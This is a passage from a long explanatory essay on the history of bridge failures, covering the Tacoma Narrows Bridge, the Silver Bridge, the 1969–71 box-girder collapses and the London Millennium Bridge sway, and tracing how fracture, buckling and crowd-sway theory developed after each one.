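Some mathematicians believe the structure, not the wind, caused the switch to twisting. A suspension bridge is nonlinear, meaning its resistance is not strictly proportional to how far it moves. In such a structure, energy can pass from one kind of oscillation to another once the first is large enough. P. J. McKenna showed in 1999 that a simple model could change from large vertical movements to twisting in this way. He objected that Billah and Scanlan had explained how small twisting motions grow, whereas witnesses had seen large vertical waves turn suddenly into large twists.

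Arioli and Gazzola's model had the dimensions of the Tacoma bridge but no wind or damping. Vertical waves like those of 7 November became unstable and set the deck twisting when their amplitude reached about 4 m. Arioli and Gazzola say this matches what witnesses saw, but Farquharson's figure of 3 ft from crest to trough corresponds to an amplitude of less than half a metre.

Song and colleagues provide a more direct test by adding wind to Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the structure. Without wind, the modeled deck did not twist until its vertical motion held about 82 million joules of energy. With wind, twisting was already growing at about 1% of that energy. When they switched off the wind partway through, the twisting stopped growing. Twisting still developed when they prevented all vertical movement, so the vertical waves were not necessary.

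This is strong evidence for flutter, although the simulation has weaknesses. It omits damping and uses air far more viscous than real air to make the calculation manageable. The simulated deck also began to twist little more than a minute after the wind started, whereas the real deck moved vertically for hours first. The slipping cable band explains that delay better than a nonlinear switch does, because the band slipped at about the right time and this explanation does not require waves larger than those Farquharson saw. A structural effect may still have helped start the twisting. WSDOT notes that experts disagree about parts of the explanation, but most accept that flutter destroyed the bridge.

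### Wind tunnels become routine

Engineers had a practical remedy long before they had a full theory. Farquharson's team tested designs for the replacement bridge, which opened in October 1950 with open trusses 33 ft deep, a wider deck and gratings in the roadway to let air through. The new bridge looked much like the suspension bridges built before deflection theory. Archives West's *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board on the Investigation of Suspension Bridges reports* documents a federal board that coordinated research on the problem from 1943 to 1949.

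Existing bridges needed attention too. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) credits the Golden Gate Bridge's deep trusses with preventing any twisting oscillation. But according to Scanlan, a model section of its deck fluttered in a wind tunnel in the 1950s, and the bridge is still only marginally stable even with the bracing engineers added around 1955.

From about 1950, designers of major suspension bridges could be expected to test a model in a wind tunnel. The practice spread more slowly to other long bridges. In 1976 Scanlan wrote that until recently most designers had been less familiar with oscillation than with steady wind loads. According to WSDOT, the United States government now requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money.

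If the Brighton collapse of 1836 was the first sign of flutter in bridges, the rule came about 114 years later, in about 1950, and the theory came 135 years later, in 1971. Counting from 1940, the delays were about 10 years and 31 years. The later starting point better measures how fast engineers worked once they recognised the problem, since for most of the preceding century they had either avoided it with stiff, heavy decks or not known that it existed. Even the 1971 theory depends on coefficients measured in a wind tunnel, so a designer who wanted to predict flutter still had to build a model.

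## The Silver Bridge, 1967: fatigue and fracture

The Silver Bridge had carried traffic over the Ohio River for 39 years when it collapsed on 15 December 1967, killing 46 people. The collapse started from a crack about 3 mm deep in one bar of a suspension chain. A crack in steel can grow unnoticed for decades, whereas the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had moved alarmingly from the start. Engineers had known for more than a century that metal can break under loads it has often carried before, but they had only recently learned to calculate how deep a crack can get before a steel part breaks.

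### Broken railway axles

In May 1842 a locomotive axle broke on a train to Paris, and at least 55 passengers died in the crash at Meudon, according to Kiel University. Railway axles often broke after years of good service. As an axle turns, each point on its surface goes from tension to compression and back. With wheels 1 m across, this happens about 32,000 times in 100 km.

Most engineers thought that this treatment gradually turned the fibrous texture of wrought iron into weak crystals. Iron consists of crystals from the start, and the broken surfaces looked crystalline because a break without stretching exposes them. In 1843 William Rankine, later the Glasgow professor who wrote on wind pressure, objected that the crystals might have been there when the axle was new. He had seen a tiny crack form around the journal (the part of the axle that turns in the bearing) and grow inwards for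 about three years before the axle broke. Petroski recounts that Rankine blamed abrupt changes in diameter and proposed gradual ones. This was good advice because an abrupt step concentrates stress, as the moulding on the Dee girders did.

Rankine described the crack again in 1854, in the discussion of *On the Fatigue and consequent Fracture of Metals*, a paper by the engineer Frederick Braithwaite. The paper collected similar failures from outside the railways. At one London brewery, cast-iron girders stood for several years under a vat that workers kept filling and emptying, then broke and killed a man. At another, a pump's cranks broke three times as the brewery made it lift water higher, but a stronger set ran day and night for twelve years. Braithwaite credited the word "fatigue" to a colleague, Joshua Field.

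The word "fatigue" suited the mistaken crystal theory better than Rankine's, since it suggests that the whole piece of metal grows tired. James (2014) dates the end of the crystal theory to 1903, when microscopes showed cracks starting from fine lines of slip on the metal's surface. Schütz (1996) writes in *A History of Fatigue* that by 1853, well before the cause was settled, French engineers had rules for replacing the axles of mail coaches after 60,000 km.

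### Wöhler's tests

August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, began by measuring the loads on axles in service. In the late 1850s he fitted carriages with a device that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 km. The greatest bending force was about a third greater than the force from the static load. He then built machines that bent and rotated axles until they broke.

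By 1870 Wöhler had shown that metal will break under a stress well below its ordinary strength if the stress is repeated many times. The size of the swing in stress matters most, although a high steady tension makes the damage worse. Wöhler recommended a safety factor of two for ordinary strength and another factor of two for fatigue, and he warned that riveted joints and sharp notches needed separate tests.

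Wöhler published his results as tables. His successor drew them as curves of stress against the number of cycles to failure, and in 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin fitted them with a formula:

S = CN⁻ᵇ

S is half the swing in stress, N is the number of cycles to failure, and C and b depend on the material. If b is 0.1, a typical value for smooth steel, halving S makes the part last about a thousand times as long. Many steels also seem to last indefinitely in dry air if S stays below a certain limit.

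A designer could now choose a safe stress without knowing how cracks grow. But the curve gives the life of a part like the test specimen, so an inspector cannot use it to predict how long an already cracked part will last.

### Calculating when a crack will run

In 1921 the British engineer A. A. Griffith explained why cracked glass breaks so easily. Elastic theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack, which would mean that any cracked object should break under the slightest load. Griffith therefore considered energy. In a stretched plate, a crack of length 2a relaxes the material around it and releases energy of πσ²a²/E for each unit of thickness, where σ is the stress away from the crack and E is the stiffness. The crack also needs energy of 4aγ to create its two faces, where γ is the energy per unit area of new surface. The first quantity grows with the square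 of the crack's length and the second only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain length the crack releases more energy than it uses and runs by itself. This happens when the stress reaches

σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

A crack four times as long halves the plate's strength.

The formula worked for glass but greatly underestimated the strength of cracked steel, which stretches around the tip of a crack and so absorbs far more energy than it takes to create the new surfaces. Few structural engineers took notice. Then in 1938 a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium broke and fell into a canal, and in January 1943 the new American tanker *Schenectady* split almost in two at its dock. Many other wartime ships also cracked. In a riveted hull a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue through the weld into the next plate.

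Investigators tested steel from the ships by the Charpy method, in which a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar and the tester measures the energy absorbed. The results led to a rule that the steel should absorb at least 15 ft-lb (20 joules) at its lowest service temperature. Rolfe points out in *Fracture and Fatigue Control in Steel Structures* that engineers later applied this figure to structures quite unlike ships. Designers can use the test to rank steels, but not to determine a safe stress or crack size.

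George Irwin, at the United States Naval Research Laboratory, provided the missing calculation in 1957:

K = Yσ√(πa)

K is the stress intensity, which measures how severely the load strains the metal at the tip of the crack. For a crack at an edge, a is its depth. Y depends on the shapes of the crack and the part, and is 1.12 for a shallow crack straight across the edge of a plate. The crack spreads rapidly when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness, K꜀, which engineers can measure in a laboratory. Irwin's method thus accounts for the energy used to stretch the metal without anyone having to calculate it.

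Rolfe compares Irwin's formula with Euler's column formula, because a deeper crack lowers the breaking stress much as extra length lowers a column's buckling stress. Neither formula includes the steel's yield strength.

In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris, working on aircraft, used K to describe fatigue as well:

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

The left side is the crack's growth in one cycle, ΔK is the change in K during that cycle, and C and m are constants that engineers find by experiment. For structural steel m is about 3. In a typical bridge steel with a stress swing of 100 MPa, an edge crack takes about 340,000 cycles to grow from 1 to 2 mm, but only about 110,000 to grow from 10 to 20 mm. A fatigue crack thus spends much of its life too small to find easily. Some engineers blame this process for the Dee and Tay collapses.

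### Two bars in each link

The Silver Bridge, named for its aluminium paint, opened in 1928 between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and the Ohio shore. Its main span was 700 ft (213 m) long and its side spans were 380 ft. The deck hung from two chains made of eyebars, which are flat steel bars with a hole at each end. A steel pin through the holes joined each link to the next. The bars were made of heat-treated steel, which was stronger than the usual kind, so each link needed only two.

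UNC Charlotte contrasts the Silver Bridge's two-bar links with those of the Florianópolis bridge in Brazil, a slightly older eyebar bridge whose designer used four bars in each link. If one of four bars breaks, the other three each carry a third more load, whereas the remaining bar in a two-bar link carries twice its usual load and pulls on the pin from one side. The towers at Point Pleasant also stood on rockers, which let them tilt as the chains moved, and they needed the chains to hold them up. At Tacoma, about 500 of the 8,700 wires in the cables broke, but the cables held and the towers stayed standing.

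At about 5 pm on 15 December 1967, in rush-hour traffic and near-freezing weather, a bar broke at the first joint west of the Ohio tower. According to *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, the NTSB's summary of the federal investigation, the other bar in the link slipped off its pin, and all three spans and both towers fell within about a minute. Thirty-one of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell with it.

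### The crack in eyebar 330

John Bennett, a metallurgist at the National Bureau of Standards, examined the broken bar, number 330. The steel below the hole had snapped with almost no stretching, while the steel above it had bent and torn. The lower side must therefore have broken first, under an ordinary load, leaving the upper side overloaded.

Bennett, in *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material from the Point Pleasant*, traced the lower break to two small fan-shaped cracks at the edge of the hole. The larger was about 0.11 inch (2.8 mm) deep. A dark grey oxide covered both cracks, unlike the loose red rust on the rest of the break, so they had existed for some time before the collapse. Nearby he found many other cracks, most of them starting from corrosion pits. They were branched and irregular, whereas fatigue cracks tend to run straight across the direction of pull.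 He concluded that the main cause was stress corrosion, in which steady tension and a corrosive environment together make a crack grow, and that the cracks would probably have formed even without traffic. The federal investigators attributed the cracks to stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue acting together.

Other explanations differ mainly over why the stress was so high. Dicker's *Point Pleasant Bridge Collapse Mechanism Analyzed* (1971) blamed friction between the bar and the pin. The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330* says the bar was defective because manufacture had left unusually high stress in it. Bennett, however, found nothing to make this bar much more likely to fail than others with a similar history. That was worrying because a nearly identical bridge stood upstream at St Marys. The authorities closed that bridge and later took it down.

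Irwin's formula shows how such a small crack could break the bar. Stress concentrates around a hole, and Roberts, Barsom and colleagues (1977), in *Fracture Mechanics for Bridge Design*, report that at the inside of the eye it exceeded the yield strength. Tests by the National Bureau of Standards put that strength at about 80,000 pounds per square inch, or 550 MPa. For a roughly semicircular crack Y is about 0.7. With a depth of 3 mm,

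K = 0.7 × 550 × √(π × 0.003) ≈ 37 MPa√m

If the crack ran from this depth, the steel's toughness was about 37 MPa√m. The Charpy results allow a rough check. At freezing point the eyebar steel absorbed only 2 to 4 ft-lb, far below the 15 in the ship rule. A conversion that bridge engineers adopted in the 1970s turns those energies into a toughness of 19 to 27 MPa√m, and then the critical depth

a = (1/π) × (K꜀/Yσ)²

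comes to between 0.8 and 1.6 mm. This is probably too low, because the conversion assumes a sudden blow and steel is tougher under slow loading. The stress also falls with distance from the hole, which the calculation ignores. Even so, both estimates put the critical depth at a few millimetres or less, in a section of steel with an area of 16 square inches (103 cm²). By the same formula, steel twice as tough under half the stress would have tolerated a crack sixteen times as deep, or nearly 50 mm.

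Bennett could not tell exactly when the original crack, about 3 mm deep, began to spread rapidly. Small side cracks, a sign of high speed, appeared only where it was about 15 mm deep, and he did not know how it had grown between those depths. Bennett and Mindlin (1973) later concluded in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* that the original crack was large enough to start the rapid fracture.

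The ordinary strength tests had not revealed that the steel was brittle. Sample bars tested in 1927 were about as strong as those in the bridge, but the steel was brittle up to at least 54°C, so the bridge was at risk in every season. The crack was inside the joint, where painters could not reach but water could collect. The investigators found that no inspection method of the time could have detected it unless workers took the joint apart.

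### Inspection and spare load paths

In 1968 Congress ordered national standards for bridge inspection, which took effect in 1971 and normally required an inspection every two years. Design rules changed too. According to Roberts and colleagues, bridge builders had paid little attention to brittle fracture before the collapse, but in 1973 AASHTO, the association of American state highway departments, adopted minimum toughness requirements for bridge steel. The requirements were based on Irwin's methods but expressed as Charpy energies, which a steelworks could easily measure.

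In 1978 AASHTO added a fracture control plan for bridges without spare load paths. It set stricter requirements for the steel and welding of fracture-critical members, those whose failure would probably bring down the bridge. Designers can avoid these requirements by using enough girders or bars that the bridge would survive losing one. Spare load paths also protect against cracks that nobody has predicted or found, which toughness calculations cannot do.

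Inspection proved less dependable. In 1983 a span of the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut fell, killing three people, after corrosion damaged the pins and hangers that held it up. Federal investigators blamed the state's inspection and maintenance. The law now requires inspectors to examine fracture-critical members from within arm's length, but *A deterministic damage tolerant design procedure for fracture critical members* notes that nobody has established how reliably they find cracks this way.

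In May 2021 inspectors on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis found a break through much of a steel tie girder, which holds the ends of an arch together. According to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*, the original crack probably dated from the girder's manufacture nearly 50 years earlier. The bridge did not fall, but it closed for three months. Inspectors had missed the fracture, though it was visible in images from 2016. The forensic engineers found no sign of fatigue growth, and ENR reports that they recommended ultrasonic tests every ten years on top of the regular close inspections.

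A closer parallel to the Silver Bridge occurred in Dresden in September 2024, when about 100 m of the Carola Bridge fell into the Elbe at night, injuring nobody. Investigators found stress-corrosion cracks in the steel tendons that held its concrete in compression. The damage had begun during construction around 1970. Engineers understood how such cracks form, but the concrete hid these, and they did not know how far the cracks had grown.

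The first sign of fatigue came from tests on mine chains that Wilhelm Albert, a German mining official, published in 1837. The theory came 126 years later, when Paris's law took its usual form in 1963. American bridge codes already limited repeated stress in some joints, but their first general rule against fracture from a crack came ten years later, with the toughness requirements of 1973. At Point Pleasant, Irwin's formula could have predicted the final break if anyone had known about the crack, but Paris's law could not have predicted how long the crack took to grow, because it does not cover stress corrosion.

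## The box-girder collapses of 1969 to 1971: buckling of thin plates

A steel box girder is a long hollow beam made of thin plates, with the road running along the top. Between November 1969 and November 1971, four large bridges of this type failed during construction, at Vienna, Milford Haven in Wales, Melbourne, and Koblenz in West Germany. Each time, thin plates buckled under compression. The failures killed 51 or 52 people, 35 of them at Melbourne's West Gate Bridge.

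### Why engineers built hollow girders

Stephenson's Britannia Bridge of 1850 was the first metal box girder. It was expensive and the trains filled it with fumes, so engineers neglected the design for a century. Lally's *Steel Box Girder Bridges* traces the revival of the design to West Germany after the Second World War, when steel was scarce and many bridges needed replacing. German engineers welded ribs under a thin steel deck, which carried the traffic and served as the girder's top flange. A closed box resists twisting far better than an open H-section like the Tacoma deck. According to Engineers Ireland, the Tacoma collapse had made engineers wary of suspension bridges.

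Inside the box, ribs called stiffeners run along the plates to keep them from buckling. Upright plates called diaphragms cross the box at intervals to hold its shape, and those above the piers pass the load down to the supports.

Builders often extended a box girder outwards from a pier, one section at a time, as at Quebec. If the girder weighs w per metre and reaches a distance L beyond the pier, the bending moment at the pier is wL²/2. In a finished row of equal spans of length L, with the supports at the right levels, the moment there is about wL²/12, a sixth as much. In the middle of a finished span the bottom plate is in tension, but in an unfinished arm the whole bottom plate is in compression, including parts that the designer may have sized for tension or for very little force.

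### Vienna and Koblenz

The Fourth Danube Bridge in Vienna was 412 m long and had three spans. On 6 November 1969 workers joined the two arms of its middle span. The warm afternoon had made the arms sag more than expected, so the workers had to shorten the girder by 15 mm at the top to make the arms fit. They planned to lower the two inner supports, which would have relieved the compression in the bottom plate, but left this until the next day.

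That evening the top of the girder cooled and tried to shorten. The piers stopped the girder from curving freely, so the cooling put the top in tension and the bottom in compression. Residents heard three loud bangs as the girder buckled in three places. It stayed up, nobody died, and repairs added only 3.5% to the cost of the bridge.

On 10 November 1971, builders at Koblenz were extending an arm over the Rhine towards the middle of a 236 m span when the arm's bottom plate buckled about half way along its length and the end dropped into the river. Engineers Ireland gives 13 deaths, while Firth, in *Learning from history*, gives 12. In the finished bridge there would have been almost no bending moment at that point, so the designers probably used few stiffeners there. During construction, however, when the arms of a uniform girder are about to meet, the moment at that point is as large as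 the moment in the middle of the finished span and acts in the opposite direction.

To let welders join two bottom plates, the designers had also kept each stiffener clear of the plate for about 18 inches (46 cm), so nothing held the plate flat there.

### The diaphragm at Milford Haven

On 2 June 1970 workers at Milford Haven were placing a 150-tonne section at the end of an arm. The arm, which was 61 m long according to Engineers Ireland and 70 m according to Structurae, buckled at the pier and fell, killing four people.

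The webs, which form the sides of the box, carry the girder's weight to the edges of the diaphragm above the pier. The diaphragm transfers it to the bearings underneath, so the steel just above them is in heavy vertical compression. Because the webs slope inwards towards the bottom, they also squeeze the diaphragm from the sides.

The arm acts like a seesaw with the pier as its pivot. If it is as long as the span behind it, each tonne at the tip adds about two tonnes to the load on the pier. In that case, the new section would have added about 300 tonnes. Once a diaphragm buckles, the box begins to flatten, and the bottom plate folds where its compression is greatest.

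The official inquiry blamed the design of the diaphragm. *Milford Haven Bridge*, in Grace's Guide, reports a later simulation by aircraft engineers, which suggested the load could have been twice the diaphragm's buckling strength. Engineers Ireland says that designers did not understand how such plates behaved and that the codes of the time reflected that gap in understanding.

### The half-spans at West Gate

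The London firm Freeman Fox & Partners designed both the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. The firm called the Milford Haven collapse a once-in-a-lifetime event and noted that the West Gate builders were using a different method. They assembled each 112 m side span on the ground as two halves, split along the centreline of the road, then jacked each half 50 m up to the tops of the piers and slid it across. Until the halves were joined, about 10 ft (3 m) of each one's top plate stuck out beyond the web with a free edge.

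The first half-span on the east side buckled by 380 mm when it left its ground supports, but the engineers lifted it anyway. They then successfully flattened the buckle by removing bolts from a joint across the top plate, letting the two plates slide over each other, and bolting them together again.

On the west side the builders stiffened the free edges, and both halves went up without buckling. But one half then stood about 115 mm higher than the other at mid-span. Jacks had closed a smaller gap on the east side, but to close this one the contractor, John Holland, put 51 tonnes of concrete blocks on the higher half, more than the resident engineer, Jack Hindshaw, had approved. Because the blocks sat at mid-span, they bent the girder as much as about 100 tonnes spread evenly along it would have. One of the eight panels of the top plate buckled near a joint. The stiffeners were weak at such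 joints because a smaller, off-centre plate bridged a 318 mm gap between their ends. By 9 September Hindshaw had noted in his diary that the blocks had obviously overstressed the steel.

The half-span stayed like this for more than a month. At about 8.30 am on 15 October, workers began removing bolts to flatten the buckle, as they had on the east side, but with the blocks still in place. After they had loosened 16 bolts, the plates slipped and jammed the rest, so the workers tightened the jammed bolts until they snapped. They removed about 37 in all. The bulge shrank from 3½ inches to just over 1 inch, but the joint could no longer carry its share of the compression. The stress in the rest of the top plate rose, and the buckle spread into two neighbouring panels and the web below.

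Workers started to put bolts back. Hindshaw arrived, telephoned another engineer for advice and wondered aloud whether to get the men off. At 11.50 am the overloaded half gave way. Its weight shifted to the other half through the partly finished joint between them, and the whole span fell. Hindshaw was among the dead, and the Victorian Government's *West Gate Bridge* also lists 18 injured.

In its report, which Hitchings quotes in his book on the disaster, the royal commission accepted that removing the bolts triggered the collapse but called it "entirely misleading" to end the explanation there. The commission mainly blamed Freeman Fox's design and the firm's failure to check the erection scheme. The factor of safety was too low at many of the approved construction stages, even without the blocks. Burton, in *Lessons learned in the design and erection of box girder bridges* (2007), compared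 the stresses and concluded that jacks would have been a better way to close the gap.

### What a dent costs

The British mathematician George Bryan calculated in 1891 when a flat plate buckles:

σ = kπ²E/(12(1 − ν²)) × (t/b)²

σ is the stress at which a plate of thickness t and width b buckles. E is again the stiffness, and ν, about 0.3 for steel, measures how much the metal widens when squeezed. For a long plate supported along both edges, k is 4. If one edge is free, as on the West Gate half-spans, k falls to about 0.43, so a plate of the same size buckles at roughly a ninth of the stress.

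For a steel panel 10 mm thick and 540 mm wide, with both edges supported, the formula gives a buckling stress of about 250 MPa, the same as the yield stress of ordinary steel. In theory, the panel can therefore carry 250 × 10 × 540 newtons, or 1,350 kN.

Now double the width to 1,080 mm. The buckling stress falls to 62 MPa, or a load of about 670 kN. Unlike a column, however, the plate does not collapse at this load. Its middle bows out, but the supported edges hold the steel beside them straight, and these strips can carry more. In 1932 Theodore von Kármán, who later helped to investigate the Tacoma collapse, replaced the buckled plate with two edge strips at the full yield stress. Their combined "effective width" is

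bₑ = b√(σ/σ_y)

where σ_y is the yield stress. For the wide plate this is about 540 mm, so it also carries about 1,350 kN, twice its buckling load.

Real plates carry less load than perfectly flat, unstressed ones. A dent makes the plate bend from the start and deepens as the load approaches the buckling load. At 60% of that load, a 2 mm dent has grown to roughly 5 mm. Welding weakens the plate further because the hot metal shrinks as it cools, leaving the steel beside the weld in tension and the rest of the plate in balancing compression. If a tenth of the width is in tension at 250 MPa, the other nine tenths are in compression at 28 MPa before the bridge carries any load.

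George Winter, at Cornell University, tested real plates and multiplied von Kármán's width by a correction, which in its later form is

1 − 0.22√(σ/σ_y)

For the 540 mm panel this reduces the strength from 1,350 to about 1,050 kN, a loss of 22%. The wider panel loses only 11%. Imperfections thus weaken a plate most when it would buckle and yield at about the same stress. Lally notes that the flanges of box-girder bridges were commonly stout enough to have little reserve strength after buckling.

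A real flange has many panels, and its stiffening ribs can buckle along with them. Designers usually calculated how stiff the ribs had to be using linear theory, which assumes perfectly flat plates and tiny deflections. In March 1971 the Belgian engineer Charles Massonnet told a conference that, in the tests under discussion, the ribs needed to be four to five times as stiff as this theory predicted. *Box Girder Bridges*, a review of several of these bridges, concludes that builders cannot keep very large, thin plates flat, so calculations that assume flat plates are unreliable.

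### The Merrison rules

The British government announced a technical committee on 5 November 1970, three weeks after the West Gate collapse, according to Hansard (1970). Its chairman was the physicist Alec Merrison. By the following summer the committee had drafted rules for checking existing designs, and the government restricted traffic on bridges until engineers had applied them. In Hansard (1971), a member of parliament says that 42 bridges were partly closed and 61 were delayed.

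Charrett (2009) reports in *Contractual lessons from construction failures* that, in England, 32 of 51 highway bridges in service needed strengthening, as did 28 of the 37 that had not yet opened. Apart from two exceptional cases, the extra steel came to at most 12.5%. In December 1972, 19 bridges still had traffic restrictions while they waited for this work (Hansard, 1972).

The committee also had diaphragms and complete box girders tested to destruction. Its final report, in 1973, came with interim rules for design and workmanship. The rules required designers to allow for dents of a standard size and for welding stresses. Lally considered them conservative, partly because they ignored some of the strength that stiffened panels have after buckling. Engineers and contractors criticised the rules heavily, and one member of parliament asked what would be left of the box girder's savings in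 weight and price. The British code BS 5400 Part 3 replaced the interim rules in 1982, as the Highways Agency's *Design of Steel Bridges* (1991) records.

The committee also recommended two independent checks, one of the finished design and one of the erection method. Engineers other than the designer would check the erection method and could veto it. After the Milford Haven collapse, the West Gate authority had also asked for an independent check, but Freeman Fox and its partner firm gave the job to an associated company. In September 1970 that company warned of overstress at some joints, but its final report arrived after the West Gate bridge collapsed. Firth says British bridge engineers still work under the Merrison system of checks.

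### Missing theory or poor supervision

The royal commission in Melbourne blamed people. The passage reproduced in Google Arts & Culture's *Utterly Unnecessary* rules out any "unexpected failure of new or untested material" and lists miscalculation, poor communication and "sheer inefficiency". Charrett's summary supports this. Freeman Fox's calculations contained many errors of arithmetic and principle, and the firm approved the original contractor's erection calculations without checking them. That contractor never received the design calculations its contract promised. John Holland, which took over the erection in 1970, had no responsibility for the stresses in the steel. The bridge authority kept pressing everyone to hurry.

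None of this explains the failures at Vienna and Koblenz, where other firms did the design. One careless office also can't explain why 60 English bridges needed strengthening, even if strict rules inflated the number. Merrison's committee concluded that engineers knew enough mechanics to design large box girders, but that the available guidance on using this knowledge "was and is inadequate". The inadequate guidance best explains the series of failures. At West Gate, though, ordinary care could have prevented the deaths, because the engineers had seen the buckle five weeks earlier and knew that the blocks had caused it.

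Thin plates had wrinkled in William Fairbairn's model tests for the Britannia Bridge in the 1840s, but the Vienna failure of 1969 was the first sign of the danger in modern stiffened box girders. Bryan's and von Kármán's theories dealt with single panels. In 1973, between three and four years after the Vienna failure, Massonnet and his colleague René Maquoi presented a theory for large stiffened flanges, and Merrison's design rules appeared.

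Britain had rules for checking existing bridges within 20 months of the Vienna collapse, but the Milford Haven and West Gate bridges had already fallen, and the Koblenz bridge fell four months after the rules were issued. East Germany hid another collapse, at Zeulenroda in August 1973, which killed four people and became known abroad only after the Berlin Wall fell. Burton found in 2007 that codes still gave too little guidance on the stiffeners of wide single-cell boxes, and warned against applying simple rules from smaller bridges to larger ones.

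## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000: sway caused by walkers

The London Millennium Bridge is a footbridge over the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and Tate Modern. It opened on 10 June 2000, swayed from side to side under the crowd, and closed on 12 June. Nobody died. Its engineers had much better computers and instruments than the designers of the earlier bridges, and they stopped the sway within two years, but researchers still disagree about how the walkers caused it.

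### Opening day

The engineering firm Arup designed the bridge with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. They wanted a slender bridge that would not block the view, so its cables run almost level beside the deck and sag only 2.3 m over the 144 m middle span. Cables this flat need a very high tension to hold up the deck. The tension in a cable is about wL²/8d, where w is the weight it carries per metre, L is the span and d is the sag. At 2 tonnes per metre, the cables' combined tension is about 22,000 kN. According to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two Arup engineers, this tension makes the bridge about as stiff sideways as it is vertically.

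People push sideways on the ground as they walk, to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. The push repeats every two steps, or about once a second. It reaches about 30 N, roughly a tenth of the varying part of the vertical force. If 400 people walk with random timing, most of their pushes cancel, and the total is typically about √400, or 20, times one person's push. That is about 600 N, compared with 12,000 N if they all walked in step. Engineers therefore paid little attention to the sideways force of a crowd.

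City Bridge Foundation's *It's 25-up for London's iconic Millennium Bridge* (2025) reports that about 90,000 people crossed on the first day, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at once. The middle span swung up to 70 mm to each side and the south span 50 mm. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2002) gives a peak sideways acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Many people had to stop and hold the balustrades, which kept the sway from growing further. The sway died down whenever the crowd thinned or stood still. The vertical movement stayed within the range Arup had predicted.

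### Earlier bridges that swayed

Several bridges had already swayed in this way. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists about 30 cases in all. The earliest case reported in detail is a footbridge at Erlach, Germany, which swayed under 300 to 400 people in 1972. Film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand, a large box-girder road bridge, swaying under demonstrators. The Golden Gate Bridge swayed in 1987, when a crowd filled it for its fiftieth anniversary.

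In 1993 the Japanese engineer Yozo Fujino and his colleagues published a study of the Toda Park footbridge, which swayed more than 10 mm to each side with up to 2,000 people on it. They estimated from video that at most 20% of the people were walking in time with the bridge.

The Solferino footbridge in Paris swayed by 2 cm on its opening day in 1999 and closed at once, although engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat. Petroski, who had forecast a major bridge failure for around 2000, writes in American Scientist that footbridge designers had dismissed the swaying road bridges as anomalies. Arup's engineers said that the earlier cases had not been widely published and that nobody had measured the force involved.

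### Adding walkers to the north span

Arup quickly made a first diagnosis. On 28 June, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported that Tony Fitzpatrick of Arup blamed people walking in step on a moving deck. To design a repair, Arup also needed to know how hard the walkers pushed on the deck.

Researchers at Imperial College and Southampton University had people walk on moving platforms, and in July 2000 Arup put 100 people on the bridge. David Newland, a Cambridge professor who advised the bridge's trust, describes the later tests. Engineers used a machine to shake the empty bridge and find its natural frequencies and damping. They then sent groups back and forth along one span at a time and recorded the movement of the deck. They could use this movement and the measured damping to calculate the force that the walkers supplied.

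In one test on the north span, which can hold about 700 people, the engineers asked people to walk at a pace that matched its sway and gradually added more walkers. Newland reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the movement grew only slightly until 166 people were walking. It then increased so violently that the engineers stopped the test, by which time the deck was moving about 20 mm to each side.

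The tests showed that the average push in the direction of the deck's movement was proportional to the deck's speed:

F = kV

In the equation F = kV, F is the average force per person, V is the sideways speed of the deck, and k is about 300 newtons for each metre per second. At a deck speed of 0.1 m/s, each person adds an average push of about 30 N. These pushes cancel some of the bridge's damping, as the wind did at Tacoma, and the sway grows once there are enough walkers.

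### The critical number of walkers

If a bridge has a damping ratio ζ, its damping resists the sway with a force of 4πζfM for each metre per second. Here f is the natural frequency of the sway and M is the modal mass, the amount of mass that effectively takes part in it. Each walker adds a push of k for each metre per second, but people near the ends of the span, where the deck hardly moves, contribute little. Averaged along the span, each walker cancels k/2 of the damping. None is left when the number of walkers reaches

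N = 8πζfM/k

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published Arup's results in November 2001. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, give values for the north span before the repair: a damping ratio of 0.0075, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a modal mass of 113,000 kg. With k at 300,

N = 8π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / 300 ≈ 73

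This is less than half the 166 walkers in the test. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, explain part of the difference. They report that the sway did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the critical number. It seemed to need a trigger, such as a gust of wind, and they advise designers to assume that one will occur. The engineers also added people faster than the sway could build up, though in Strogatz and colleagues' model this raises the apparent limit only from 148 to above 160. Finally, 300 is a single value of k proposed for all frequencies, and a critical number of 166 would imply a k of about 130 for this span. The formula therefore appears to err on the safe side here.

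The formula also explains why nobody had noticed the problem on so many other bridges. A bridge can carry crowds just below its critical number for years with hardly any sway, so its past behaviour doesn't show how it will respond to a slightly larger crowd.

### The repair

Arup considered stiffening the bridge so that its natural frequencies would be too high for walkers to excite. The firm put the lowest safe frequency at about 1.3 Hz, but the middle span's slowest sway was at 0.49 Hz. Roughly tripling the frequency would take nine times the stiffness, and more in practice because the extra steel would add weight. Full bracing under the deck would have added only a few per cent.

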